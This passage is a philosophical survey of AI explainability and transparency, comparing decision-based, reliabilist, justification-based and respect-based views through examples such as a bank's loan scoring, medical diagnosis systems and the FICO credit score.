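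The figure of 0.12 is an estimate of what is possible, and no explanation achieved it. No doctors took part. The "human" decisions came from rules that Guo and colleagues applied to radiologists' reports, so the study reports no behavioural value for this example. The estimate also depends on how they grouped the X-rays. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who had seen the outcome for each one would appear to be perfect. To avoid this, they grouped similar images and calculated the risk for each group. A good radiologist might notice details that the grouping loses and so beat the supposedly ideal benchmark.

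### Better decisions without better information

Spiegelhalter describes a trial in which junior doctors in an emergency department used a computer program to diagnose abdominal pain. Over 29 months, 40 doctors saw more than 5,000 patients. Some doctors worked as usual, some had to fill in a form with their initial diagnosis, and others used both the form and the program. The program was clumsy and only 64% accurate, and its diagnoses of appendicitis were right less than half the time. Doctors used it in only half of the cases and very rarely corrected a wrong diagnosis because of it. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter attributes this to the forms and the computer encouraging junior doctors to commit themselves to a diagnosis.

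A hospital that looked only at the decisions might have concluded that the program's advice was informative. An explanation could have a similar effect by making people slow down or take a case more seriously. That may be a good reason to keep it, but it does not show that the explanation informed anyone. One way to check is to give some users a sham explanation that looks the same but contains no information.

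Another way is to ask users what they believe. In Guo and colleagues' method for the biopsy problem, the doctor states the probability of disease and receives the score of the action that would be best if this probability were correct. However, this scoring considers only whether the stated probability is above or below 50%. If two doctors see a marked patient, one might say 80%, which is right, and the other 51%. Both would choose a biopsy and get the same score, although only one of them is well informed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat the scoring with other values for no biopsy. Guo and colleagues do use a range of such values, but they do so because the right utilities may not be known. For instance, doctors may regard a missed disease as worse in a younger patient than in an older one.

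The value of an explanation depends on the choice of utilities. Suppose a biopsy is unusually dangerous for some patients, so that going without one is worth 0.9 to them. Even marked patients would average only 0.8 with a biopsy, so none of them should have one, and the sign on the X-ray is worth nothing, though it is as true and as easy to understand as before. If the hospital chooses the utilities, it partly decides what counts as a good decision, which brings back the worry about paternalism. If the patients choose, the same explanation can be valuable for one and worthless for another.

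The scoring also treats each patient separately. A doctor could have a good average score while missing the disease mostly in women, and researchers would see this unfairness only if they compared the groups.

### Does transparency then depend on the reader's diligence?

Suppose two loan officers receive the same explanation. One reads it and notices that a score is wrong, while the other clicks past it. If transparency meant better decisions, the bank would be transparent to the first officer but not the second, and perhaps less transparent to both when they were tired.

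It helps to measure an explanation's effect on all its intended users under their normal working conditions. If officers have two minutes for a file and need ten to read the explanation, the bank is at fault. But if nearly all of them use it well, an officer who ignores it has little to complain about. O'Neill also expects some effort from the reader, since "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry". The bank is responsible for making that inquiry possible.

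None of the values in Guo and colleagues' framework can reliably show which explanations help people without testing them on real readers. The theoretical value doesn't depend on a real reader, but it is the same for good and useless explanations. They also calculate what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, R_Z − R_∅. This differs between explanations, but they warn that it may not predict which ones work best in practice. For example, a note that the AI is right in 60% of cases gives no information about a particular patient, but it may make a doctor look at the X-ray more carefully.

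Good decisions are therefore better seen as the purpose of transparency than as its definition. A bank that gives its officers the relevant information in a form they can use has been transparent, even if nobody reads it. In that case the transparency has not achieved its purpose, and the bank has reason to find out why.

### What if nobody knows the right answer?

Guo and colleagues' method requires a definable true state and cases in which researchers know what it was. Often a true state exists but nobody learns it. In the biopsy problem, the doctor does not find out whether a patient who had no biopsy was ill, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers can sometimes get around this with a second source of evidence, such as the blood tests in the hospital data. A bank could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would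 normally refuse, at some cost.

Some judgement calls, such as which of two talented students deserves a scholarship, may have no right answer. Guo and colleagues' values are undefined in those cases. Researchers could use the majority opinion of experts in place of a right answer, but they would then be measuring how much an explanation makes people agree with experts.

The less formal versions of the view still apply to such cases. A rejected student can check whether the committee considered the right exam results and use a clear statement of its criteria to challenge the decision. In Buchholz's terms, the goal is to contest the decision, and researchers could test whether students who see an explanation write better appeals. Somebody would have to judge the appeals, and people may disagree about their quality as much as they do about the scholarship.

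## The view that reliability or justification matters more than insight into the system

A loan officer could decide well using a score that nobody can explain, as long as the bank had tested the scoring system thoroughly and its scores had usually been right. Some philosophers conclude that demanding insight into AI systems is a mistake. One group thinks users need to know how reliable the system is. Another thinks they need to understand why a particular decision is correct, and that how the system reached it hardly matters. Either group would let a bank use a system its officers cannot interpret, provided the officers had the information that group considers necessary.

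### Medicine often works without explanations

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that reliability matters more than insight into how a system works, using medicine as his main example. People expect experts to explain themselves because in some fields experts can. A structural engineer knows what forces act on a bridge and can explain why one design will stand and another will not. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were still right to use these drugs because patients got better.

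Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because theory suggested that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

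London would therefore judge a diagnostic system mainly by whether it works. If a hospital chooses a simpler system over a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed. Unless patients gain something else in return, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against this charge. The charge also holds only if accuracy and simplicity really conflict. Rudin thinks they often don't, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that several empirical studies found no clear trade-off.

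In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) points out a weakness in the comparison with aspirin, which is that a drug is not a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance that it helped patients with similar symptoms, and a colleague can evaluate that reason. An AI system that recommends a treatment does part of the deciding, so it is more like the doctor than the drug. London's partial answer is that doctors often rely on associations they cannot spell out, especially for patients unlike those in clinical trials. That is true, but a colleague can at least ask the doctor what she had in mind, and may discover that she forgot something.

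London's discussion of pneumonia is more persuasive. A neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. The researchers, Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate model that they could read, so they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and could even help find patients for whom standard care is not enough. But it could not identify who would be safe without intensive care, and its developers had never tested it for that. On this view, each system should be used only for the decisions it has been tested for. Still, a list of approved uses only protects against misuses that somebody has thought of, and a model that people can read may reveal others.

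### What reliabilism asks of testing

The general theory behind this position is reliabilism. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. For example, someone who sees a friend across the street is justified in believing that the friend is there, although hardly anyone can say how they recognise a face. *Why reliabilism is not enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people generally think about machine learning this way without realising it.

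Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021 and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, if a reliable system recommends a dose of chemotherapy, the doctor is justified in trusting the dose, even if nobody can say how the system calculated it. They write that their theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

Defenders of this view mean more by "reliable" than a good result on a test. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, presents reliability as an alternative to transparency, the attempt to justify belief in an output by showing how the system computed it. A later definition of Durán's, which Buijsman quotes, requires people to specify, code, use and maintain the system with the help of "reliability indicators". These include measures of accuracy, formal methods and expert judgement. For example, a system that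 scores people's criminality from their faces might do well on a technical test but still not count as reliable, because experts have good grounds to think that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

London argues that developers should state which decisions a system is for, much as a drug's label states what it treats. They should also test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, to find out where its accuracy breaks down. One dataset is not enough because a system can succeed in one hospital by picking up a clue that exists only there, such as a mark that one X-ray machine leaves on its images. Like Spiegelhalter, London wants field trials, which should compare the system with standard care, and monitoring afterwards. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem in medicine insofar as it might undermine a system's ability to work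 beyond the data it learned from, or prevent doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace such tests. Suppose the bank installs a program that explains the scores. The officer now needs a reason to believe the explanations, and if the bank installed another program to explain the first, she would need a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman replies that most explanation programs are not opaque themselves, and that many of their results correctly describe some part of the system's behaviour. The line about 4,000 more in income is an example. Like Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong, Durán and Jongsma's argument is stronger against models that imitate the scoring system, because somebody has to test how good the imitation is.

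Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, reaches a similar position by asking what people want interpretability for. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who treat a lack of interpretability as the problem overlook other solutions. A bank can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups and examining the data from which the system learned. Knowing which features the system tracks helps the officer decide how much weight a score deserves. Agreement between the officer and the system should make the officer more confident if they considered different evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if both looked only at income. Krishnan accepts that interpretability can be one of several useful tools, and that scientists looking for causal explanations may need it.

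### Is this application an exception?

Even a thorough test gives an average, while the officer has to decide about one applicant. Suppose nine in ten applicants have an ordinary credit history, and the bank's system is right about 95% of them. The remaining applicants have recently moved from abroad, and it is right about only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

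An officer who knows only that the system is right 91.5% of the time will trust it far too much when the applicant arrived last year. The bank could publish separate figures for the two groups. But every applicant belongs to many groups, and there may be too few people of the same age, occupation and country of origin to calculate a useful rate. Software can also warn the officer that an application is unlike the ones in the training data, but as Buijsman points out, the warning does not show whether the system handled it sensibly or made a gross mistake. An explanation might show this if the officer knows enough about lending to judge it, though Buijsman suspects that this is partly an empirical question.

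The officer's own opinion matters too. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the officer 80%, the question is simply whether the applicant will repay, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

| Who is right | Calculation | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Only the officer | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |

When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 69% of the time (0.18/0.26). That is still a reason to follow it if the officer knows nothing else, but a much weaker one than the 90% figure suggests. A reliabilist can accept this and ask the bank for better statistics. But 69% is also an average, and it may not hold when the officer disagrees because of a particular fact, such as the applicant's new job.

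An accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions either. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. In another experiment, by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with a system that was 86% accurate. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they did no better than people without AI. Finding out whether a system improves decisions requires testing it together with its users, as London's proposed trials could do.

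Smart and colleagues argue that in some high-stakes areas people need more justification than a reliable process provides. If a system predicts reoffending well, a parole board has grounds to believe its prediction, but the board needs further moral grounds to keep somebody in prison because of it.

If reliability matters most, understandable output is not enough. An officer can understand that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score by 12 points without knowing how often the scores are wrong. The officer could do without that explanation but needs an understandable account of the system's record, including which decisions it is suitable for and how well it performs for similar applicants.

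### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that people need more than reliability. At a parole hearing, for example, showing that the psychiatrist is usually right is not enough. A prisoner who stays in prison wants to know what makes her a danger to society, and if the board releases her, the public may want to know why she no longer is one. Muralidharan and Savulescu call this kind of understanding justifiability. It requires grasping the features that make a decision correct. For example, a treatment may be the correct choice because it is likely to work and fits the patient's values.

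Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, rely on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, and he donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This motivates him but does not justify the donation, which could put other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor instead. Babic and colleagues compare good justifications to the work of appeal courts, which examine the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and generally do not ask what actually motivated the judge.

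Some philosophers think that explanations of an AI system's outputs can work like the reasons people give for their actions, even though the system has no motives in the ordinary sense. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. People can understand the ban by knowing what the members believed and wanted, without scanning their brains, provided that this account is short and lets people predict what the council will do in other cases. Zerilli would accept the same kind of explanation for a machine's decision. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background in effect "believed" that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows about wolves can reject that belief. Deeper explanations would be necessary mainly in special cases, such as malfunctions or correlations that nobody can make sense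 of.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with responsibility. In their example, a system ranks a black woman last among the applicants for a management job. If Herbert, the human resources manager, follows the ranking without knowing the reasons for it, it is hard to blame him for any discrimination. If he disagrees with it, he cannot tell whether the system is unfair or its ranking reflects something he missed. Baum and colleagues therefore want systems to give reasons that Herbert can weigh before he decides.

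Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that existing methods cannot supply such reasons. There are two main families of theories about explaining an action by reasons. In the first, the explanation refers to the agent's mental causes or dispositions, which must include some sense that a consideration favours the action. It is unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to that. In the second, the explanation shows the action in a positive light from the agent's point of view. This requires an agent with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and somebody who can say why the agent thought one thing mattered more than another. Explanation software cannot do this for a model. Graff prefers to call the software's results causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead to overreliance.

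*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* raises another problem with Zerilli's comparison with people. People who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. An officer who tells one applicant that two missed payments are too many will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, while a scoring system's explanations put no such pressure on it. By contrast, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explaining outputs by a system's own reasons in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

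Zerilli could accept part of Graff's argument, because Zerilli claims only that treating machines as if they had beliefs helps people predict what they will do, not that machines literally have beliefs. But speaking this way could mislead a loan officer. If a colleague gives a short credit history as a reason for refusal, the officer may fairly assume that the colleague wondered why it was short. Drawing the same conclusion from the system's "reason" would be an out-of-scope inference. Graff's advice seems right here, because saying that the short history lowered the score by 12 points gives the officer the same information with less risk of misunderstanding.

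### Dave's treatment and a health-care algorithm

Muralidharan and Savulescu think that even a perfectly faithful account of how a system reached its output would often not help. They imagine Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but he would lose his appetite and get mouth sores. Food is central in Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. Palliative care would therefore suit him better, although he does not see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

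If Susan and Dave learn only that the system used Dave's ethnic group, they may well reject the advice as prejudiced and make the wrong decision. Ethnic group was a proxy that happened to correlate with what mattered. Knowing that the system is reliable would not help Susan much either. She has rechecked her reasoning and found no mistake, so she cannot tell whether she or the system is wrong. She needs somebody to point out that Dave cares about food. She typed his background into the notes herself, but did not think about what it meant for his treatment.

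A hypothetical system called Justifiable AI consists of an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model that generates arguments for them. Developers would train the second model on the relevant subject matter, including moral philosophy. Its arguments need not describe how the first model reached its recommendations, so they need not be faithful in the sense Rudin emphasizes. Unlike a track record, a good argument of this kind can show Susan that a case is an exception. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time and gives no justification, while another is right 80% of the time and does. If they disagree, Susan should follow the second system, despite the first system's better record, when the second system's argument contains decisive evidence that the first is wrong about this patient.

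Muralidharan and Savulescu also discuss a real algorithm, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. A health-care system used it to allocate resources to patients, with expected medical costs as a proxy for medical need. It estimated costs accurately, but black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so it underestimated how much care they needed. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that somebody could know exactly how the algorithm calculated costs and still not know whether the allocation was right. It was wrong for black patients if resources should go to those in greatest need, but expected costs might be a good proxy if resources should go to those who would benefit most.

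Muralidharan and Savulescu underrate the value of knowing that the algorithm predicted costs. No description of the algorithm can settle what the resources are for, but anyone who knows what it predicted can ask whether costs differ from need, and for which patients. A doctor who reads only a sensible argument for one patient's place on the list has no reason to ask this.

Their own loan example shows the same difficulty. Sam, who is black, has a credit score of 680, and the bank's system recommends refusal because his score is under 720 and his income falls in a certain range. That rule would be reasonable if it applied to everyone, but the system typically rejects similar white applicants only if their score is about 660. A banker who sees one file at a time will find each justification acceptable. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that regular audits could compare the justifications and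 expose the inconsistency, and that interpretable systems need audits too. This is a fair reply, but it means that decisions can each have a good justification and still be biased, in the sense of unfair between groups. Even Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

### Can the reader spot a bogus justification?

Justifiable AI would produce an argument whether or not the recommendation was correct. If people find its bad arguments convincing, it could do more harm than a system that gives no arguments at all. Muralidharan and Savulescu have three answers to this objection:

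- Whether people can recognise a genuine justification is a separate question from whether it justifies the decision.
- Developers can make the system reliable as well as justifiable, so that there are fewer wrong recommendations to defend.
- People are even worse at producing sound arguments of their own than at finding mistakes in other people's, which is why science has peer review.

The distinction between a genuine justification and a recognisable one is correct, but it does not help a user who has to act on the argument. If Susan cannot tell a sound argument from a bogus one, reading one does not make her better informed. Greater reliability would help, though it may also make users less careful, as it seems to have done with Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Peer reviewers are experts who set out to find mistakes, while a loan officer may have two minutes. The relevant comparison is also between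 users who see a persuasive argument and users who do not. Users could be better at criticising arguments than at inventing them and still catch fewer of the system's mistakes when they see such an argument. Experiments with persuasive justifications can test this.

Muralidharan and Savulescu expect bogus arguments to be detectable, because an attempt to justify a wrong decision must contain a mistake in fact or reasoning. They add that language models invent more falsehoods when asked to defend something false. A doctor might well notice an invented test result. But an argument can also go wrong by leaving something out, and their own example shows how hard that is to notice. Suppose the system had recommended chemotherapy for Dave because it could give him several more years with moderate side effects. Susan had reasoned the same way and checked her reasoning twice without finding the gap,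 so the system's argument would only have made her more confident.

Babic and colleagues, who share an author with the proposal for Justifiable AI, are more cautious and say that justifications should generally not be automated. They argue that machines are good at retrieving facts but not at choosing between competing values, as when deciding whether a kidney should go to the patient who needs it most or the one who would live longest with it. If people have to do the moral reasoning, a hospital is less likely to hand out fluent arguments that nobody has thought through. But it could hardly write a new justification for every recommendation, and a general defence of its policy would not have told Susan that she had overlooked Dave's love of food.

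People who put justification first would therefore also deny that understandable output is enough. Susan could understand that Dave's ethnic group influenced the recommendation without knowing why palliative care was right for him. An understandable justification comes closer to what she needs, but only if it is sound and she can check it, for example by asking Dave how much food matters to him.

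## The view that transparency is owed out of respect and must not manipulate

Suppose the bank's scores are accurate and fair, its loan officers use them well, and explaining a score would not change any officer's decision. An applicant who is refused a loan may still think the bank owes her an explanation. Several philosophers would agree, though they differ about what the explanation should contain and who else has a claim to one. Others warn that a bank can fail to respect people by using truthful explanations of its scores to manipulate them.

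### A perfect selection system that nobody can plan around

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a government that fills all its jobs with a system called GOV-1. Applicants complete a questionnaire, and GOV-1 picks better candidates than any team of people or any other software. The government takes responsibility for GOV-1's mistakes, and rejected applicants can demand a second assessment without AI. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether high grades matter more than a year abroad, or whether it was a mistake to give up a role in the student union for an extra maths course. She also cannot weigh the job against her other goals, such as starting a family or learning the sitar, because she does not know what she would have to do to get it.

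Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's life through deliberate action according to one's own plans. Making GOV-1 even more accurate would not help. Vaassen defines a system as transparent to people to the extent that they are in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. This means knowing which changes to the input would change the output, or at least its probability. Someone without this knowledge therefore does not know how to influence the result. It is also hard to hold the student responsible for failing to qualify if she could not find out how to do so.

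The affected person has the claim to transparency here, and she needs the information years before she applies. She needs to know patterns that hold for most people, for example that a degree is almost always necessary. She also needs several options to choose from, since a change that is easy for one person can be hard for another. Many true explanations would be useless to her, such as a list of the internal units that activated each other, or the fact that a Twitter name without digits would raise the chances of a few unusual applicants by 0.02%. Vaassen admits that it is an open question whether software can reliably provide the information she needs.

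### Self-advocacy against powerful institutions

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He cannot defend himself, and he could not have avoided arrest by obeying the rules, because he does not know what they are. Teachers in Washington, D.C., faced something similar after the city introduced a model in 2009 to identify poor performers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

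According to Vredenburgh, Josef K. and the teachers lacked the means for informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities that people need to further their interests within an institution. These are the abilities to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their behaviour to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Such institutions can be private, and a bank may qualify in a society where people need credit to carry out their plans.

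Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to useful information only if that right protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh argues that explanations meet these conditions and concludes that decision-makers in such institutions owe explanations to the people they decide about.

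What people need to be told depends on what they want to do. To contest a decision or argue for a different rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know the rule and what generally helps people meet it. So besides telling the applicant that her short credit history lowered her score by 12 points, the bank would have to say why it judges people by their credit history and what usually makes borrowers more likely to repay.

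Understandable output is not always enough for self-advocacy, because people may also need to know the reasons behind a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known what to make of "red". Similarly, a job applicant may understand that she was rejected because of her credit score without knowing that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

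Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free access to experts. This is meant to answer the objection that explanations simple enough for everyone will be too crude to help, while tailoring them to each person will cost too much. Knowing the general rules can be surprisingly useful. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that assumed people had earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal work, so they received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their individual notices. The experts would be like the caseworkers in Indiana whom welfare claimants used to call to find out which signature was missing from a form. After the state automated the process, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and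 had nobody to ask.

This answer works less well for systems whose rules nobody can read. Vredenburgh would explain them with simpler models that imitate them, but Rudin warns that such models can be unfaithful to the originals. Vredenburgh accepts that it may not be possible to explain some systems accurately. If such a system distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, the right to explanation can forbid its use. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are hard or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. But GOV-1 has excellent outcomes if only the quality of the recruits counts, so an outcome-based test would also have to consider whether applicants can plan their lives.

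Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's version of the right is less general than its name suggests, since it does not apply when little is at stake.

### What the bank owes the public

An applicant can know which features lowered her score without knowing whether a bank should judge anyone by them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, think that the public should be able to debate this question. Explanations of single decisions can mislead people about it, for example by hiding discrimination by postcode. A counterfactual may also show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, which looks like discrimination even if the developers included race to make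 errors equally common in all groups.

Under design publicity, the bank would have to publish four kinds of information:

- **Value:** the goals of the system, such as profit, and the limits on them, such as fairness, with the reasons for both.
- **Translation:** how the developers turned these goals into something a computer can measure, including which definition of fairness they chose.
- **Performance:** how well the system achieves the goals, and how and on what data the developers tested it.
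- **Consistency:** proof that the bank applies the same rules to everyone, and a notice whenever the rules change.

Information about translation can expose questionable choices that would otherwise look like technical details. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. When the vendor reveals that the system treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, security experts can object.

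Design publicity does not guarantee the applicant a correct decision. Any system that predicts repayment will reject some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that even these refusals can be justified, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that if an institution is just and follows its rules impartially, the results are just too. Exceptions to the rules can undermine this justification, as in their example of a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery until the head physician's son needs it and a member of staff gives it to him.

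The loan officer may still override the score in some cases. Making an exception for this applicant because she has signed a contract for a better job differs from making one for the physician's son, as long as the bank would do the same for everyone with such a contract. The bank could publish that policy along with the rest of the design.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar also defends a duty to the public, arguing that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. None of these arguments gives the loan officer a claim of her own. She needs to understand the score mainly so that the bank can meet its duties to the applicant and the public. But both she and the applicant have a claim not to be manipulated.

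### Can a true explanation manipulate?

Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation?*, argues that disclosure can be a way of controlling people. When a company reveals how its algorithm works, it sets norms for behaviour and gives a scientific story that seems to justify them, so people follow the norms less critically. Wang's main example, which Klenk (2023) discusses in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, is the FICO credit score. More than 90% of US lenders use it, and the kinds of data behind it are public. Borrowers learn that paying bills on time improves their score. They gradually come to see paying on time as what responsible people do and the score as neutral, and they stop asking whether the system is unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge these borrowers interest with less risk of default. Wang considers this manipulation because a powerful party exploits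 people's weaknesses for its own ends.

Vaassen would presumably welcome the same disclosure, because it helps borrowers plan. Both could be right, since a borrower can learn how to satisfy a rule and forget that the rule could be different. Vredenburgh's requirement that institutions give reasons for their rules should reduce this danger, because people can then ask whether the reasons are good.

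Franke replied that even if transparency influences people as Wang describes, that influence is not necessarily good or bad, and people can have good reasons for different attitudes towards it. For example, one borrower may be glad of a habit that saves her late fees, while another resents having to organise her finances around a lender's formula. Franke also doubted that people should always reflect on what they do. In *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), Wang insists that the danger is a moral concern for everyone, and that society has a duty both to make algorithmic systems transparent and to keep that transparency sensitive to who holds power.

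Klenk thinks Wang is right that transparency can manipulate, but for the wrong reason. People's tendency to treat norms as objective is part of normal social life and often useful, so it is not clear why relying on it counts as exploiting a weakness. If the FICO system is unfair, the system itself is at fault, and keeping it secret would hardly make it fairer. Klenk concedes that disclosure might help an unfair system survive, but points out that there is no evidence people would be better off without it.

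Klenk instead proposes the indifference view, on which an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, if a politician puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up racial hatred, and not to show voters a reason to support the politician, the advertisement is manipulative whether or not it works.

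The test applies to the choice of means, not the decision to be transparent. An organisation may decide to explain its algorithm because this is the right thing to do, and then choose between a text and a video. It is manipulating people if it chooses the video to make itself popular, but not if it does so because they will understand it better. On the same view, an honest attempt to inform people is not manipulative even if it fails, and an attempt to steer them can be manipulative even if it benefits them.

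### Two notes about the same loan

Suppose the bank can add one of two notes to the file with the score of 41. The applicant has just signed a contract for a better job, and the system has not taken this into account. Both notes are true and easy for the loan officer to understand.

| Note on the officer's screen | Why the bank chose it |
|---|---|
| A short credit history lowered this score by 12 points. The score does not reflect the applicant's new job. | In a trial, it helped officers see when they had reason to depart from a score. |
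| A short credit history lowered this score by 12 points. Credit history is a strong predictor of repayment. | In a trial, officers who read it overrode the fewest scores. |

By Klenk's test, only the second note is manipulative, because the bank chose it to secure acceptance without caring whether it would help the officer see reasons for or against relying on the score. The test depends on why the bank chose a note, not just on the wording. If officers had been underestimating the importance of credit history and the bank had chosen the second note to correct this, it would not have been manipulative. The first note would have been manipulative if the bank had chosen it only to impress an inspector, even though it contains exactly what the officer needs to know.

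The bank could manipulate the applicant in the same way, by picking whichever true explanation leads to the fewest appeals. *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (Klenk, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which an organisation explains a credit-rating algorithm to comply with the law and build trust. The explanation is manipulative if the organisation did not design it to show people why the system deserves their trust.

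Understandable output can therefore be manipulative even if it is true. The officer may still end up correctly informed, because Klenk's test is about how the bank treats her. Experimenters would have to find out separately what she believes.

### Are the bank's intentions too hard to observe?

The officer sees only the note, not the reasons for choosing it, and there may be no single reason. A lawyer may have wanted to comply with a regulation, a designer may have wanted a clear screen, and a manager may have wanted fewer overrides. Klenk admits that it is unclear whose motives count. One tentative suggestion is to look at the function of an explanation instead of anyone's intentions. Another is to allow other motives, as long as the aim of revealing reasons makes a real difference to which explanation is chosen. One could ask whether the bank would have kept the first note if that note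 had led officers to override more scores.

Records can provide some evidence of why the bank chose a particular note. If the bank tested ten notes and measured only how often officers overrode the score, it was not selecting notes for the information they gave. An auditor could also compare the chosen note with the rejected ones. Experiments that measure how strongly explanations persuade people cannot by themselves show why a bank chose those explanations.

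The motive matters even when the note happens to be informative. A bank that cares only about acceptance will replace a helpful note as soon as a less helpful one gets more acceptance, so its officers have less reason to trust the next note. But Klenk's test seems too broad in some cases. Klenk suggests that transparency may be manipulative when developers use a method just because it was available in a software library. If they did not want to steer anyone, it seems more natural to call them careless than manipulative.

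Franke also worried in 2024 that campaigns against manipulation can themselves become authoritarian. Someone who claims to protect people's "higher selves" may impose their own idea of what those people should want. Klenk answers that the indifference view only requires an influencer to try to reveal reasons, and does not prescribe what anyone should conclude. The view also leaves open whether a manipulative explanation is permissible all things considered. A regulator who wanted to ban the bank's second note would need a further argument, for example that it leads officers to ignore relevant facts.

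### Is a duty that improves no decision empty?

Explaining a score may be worthwhile even if it changes nothing the officer does, because other people make decisions too. The student in Vaassen's example can choose her courses better if she knows which criteria GOV-1 uses, even if it keeps selecting the same kind of candidate. An applicant who knows the bank's reasons can decide whether to appeal, and the public can decide whether to demand a different rule.

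However, this reply does not show that transparency is valuable when nobody can use it. Vaassen says that the argument from autonomy concerns transparency as a means, and leaves open whether it has value of its own. Vredenburgh points out that someone denied state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who will never want another, cannot appeal and has no influence on the rules. A refusal without reasons may still seem to treat her as a thing to be sorted, but that would need a separate argument. Arguments from autonomy and self-advocacy give the bank a better reason to let her appeal than to explain a decision she can do nothing about.

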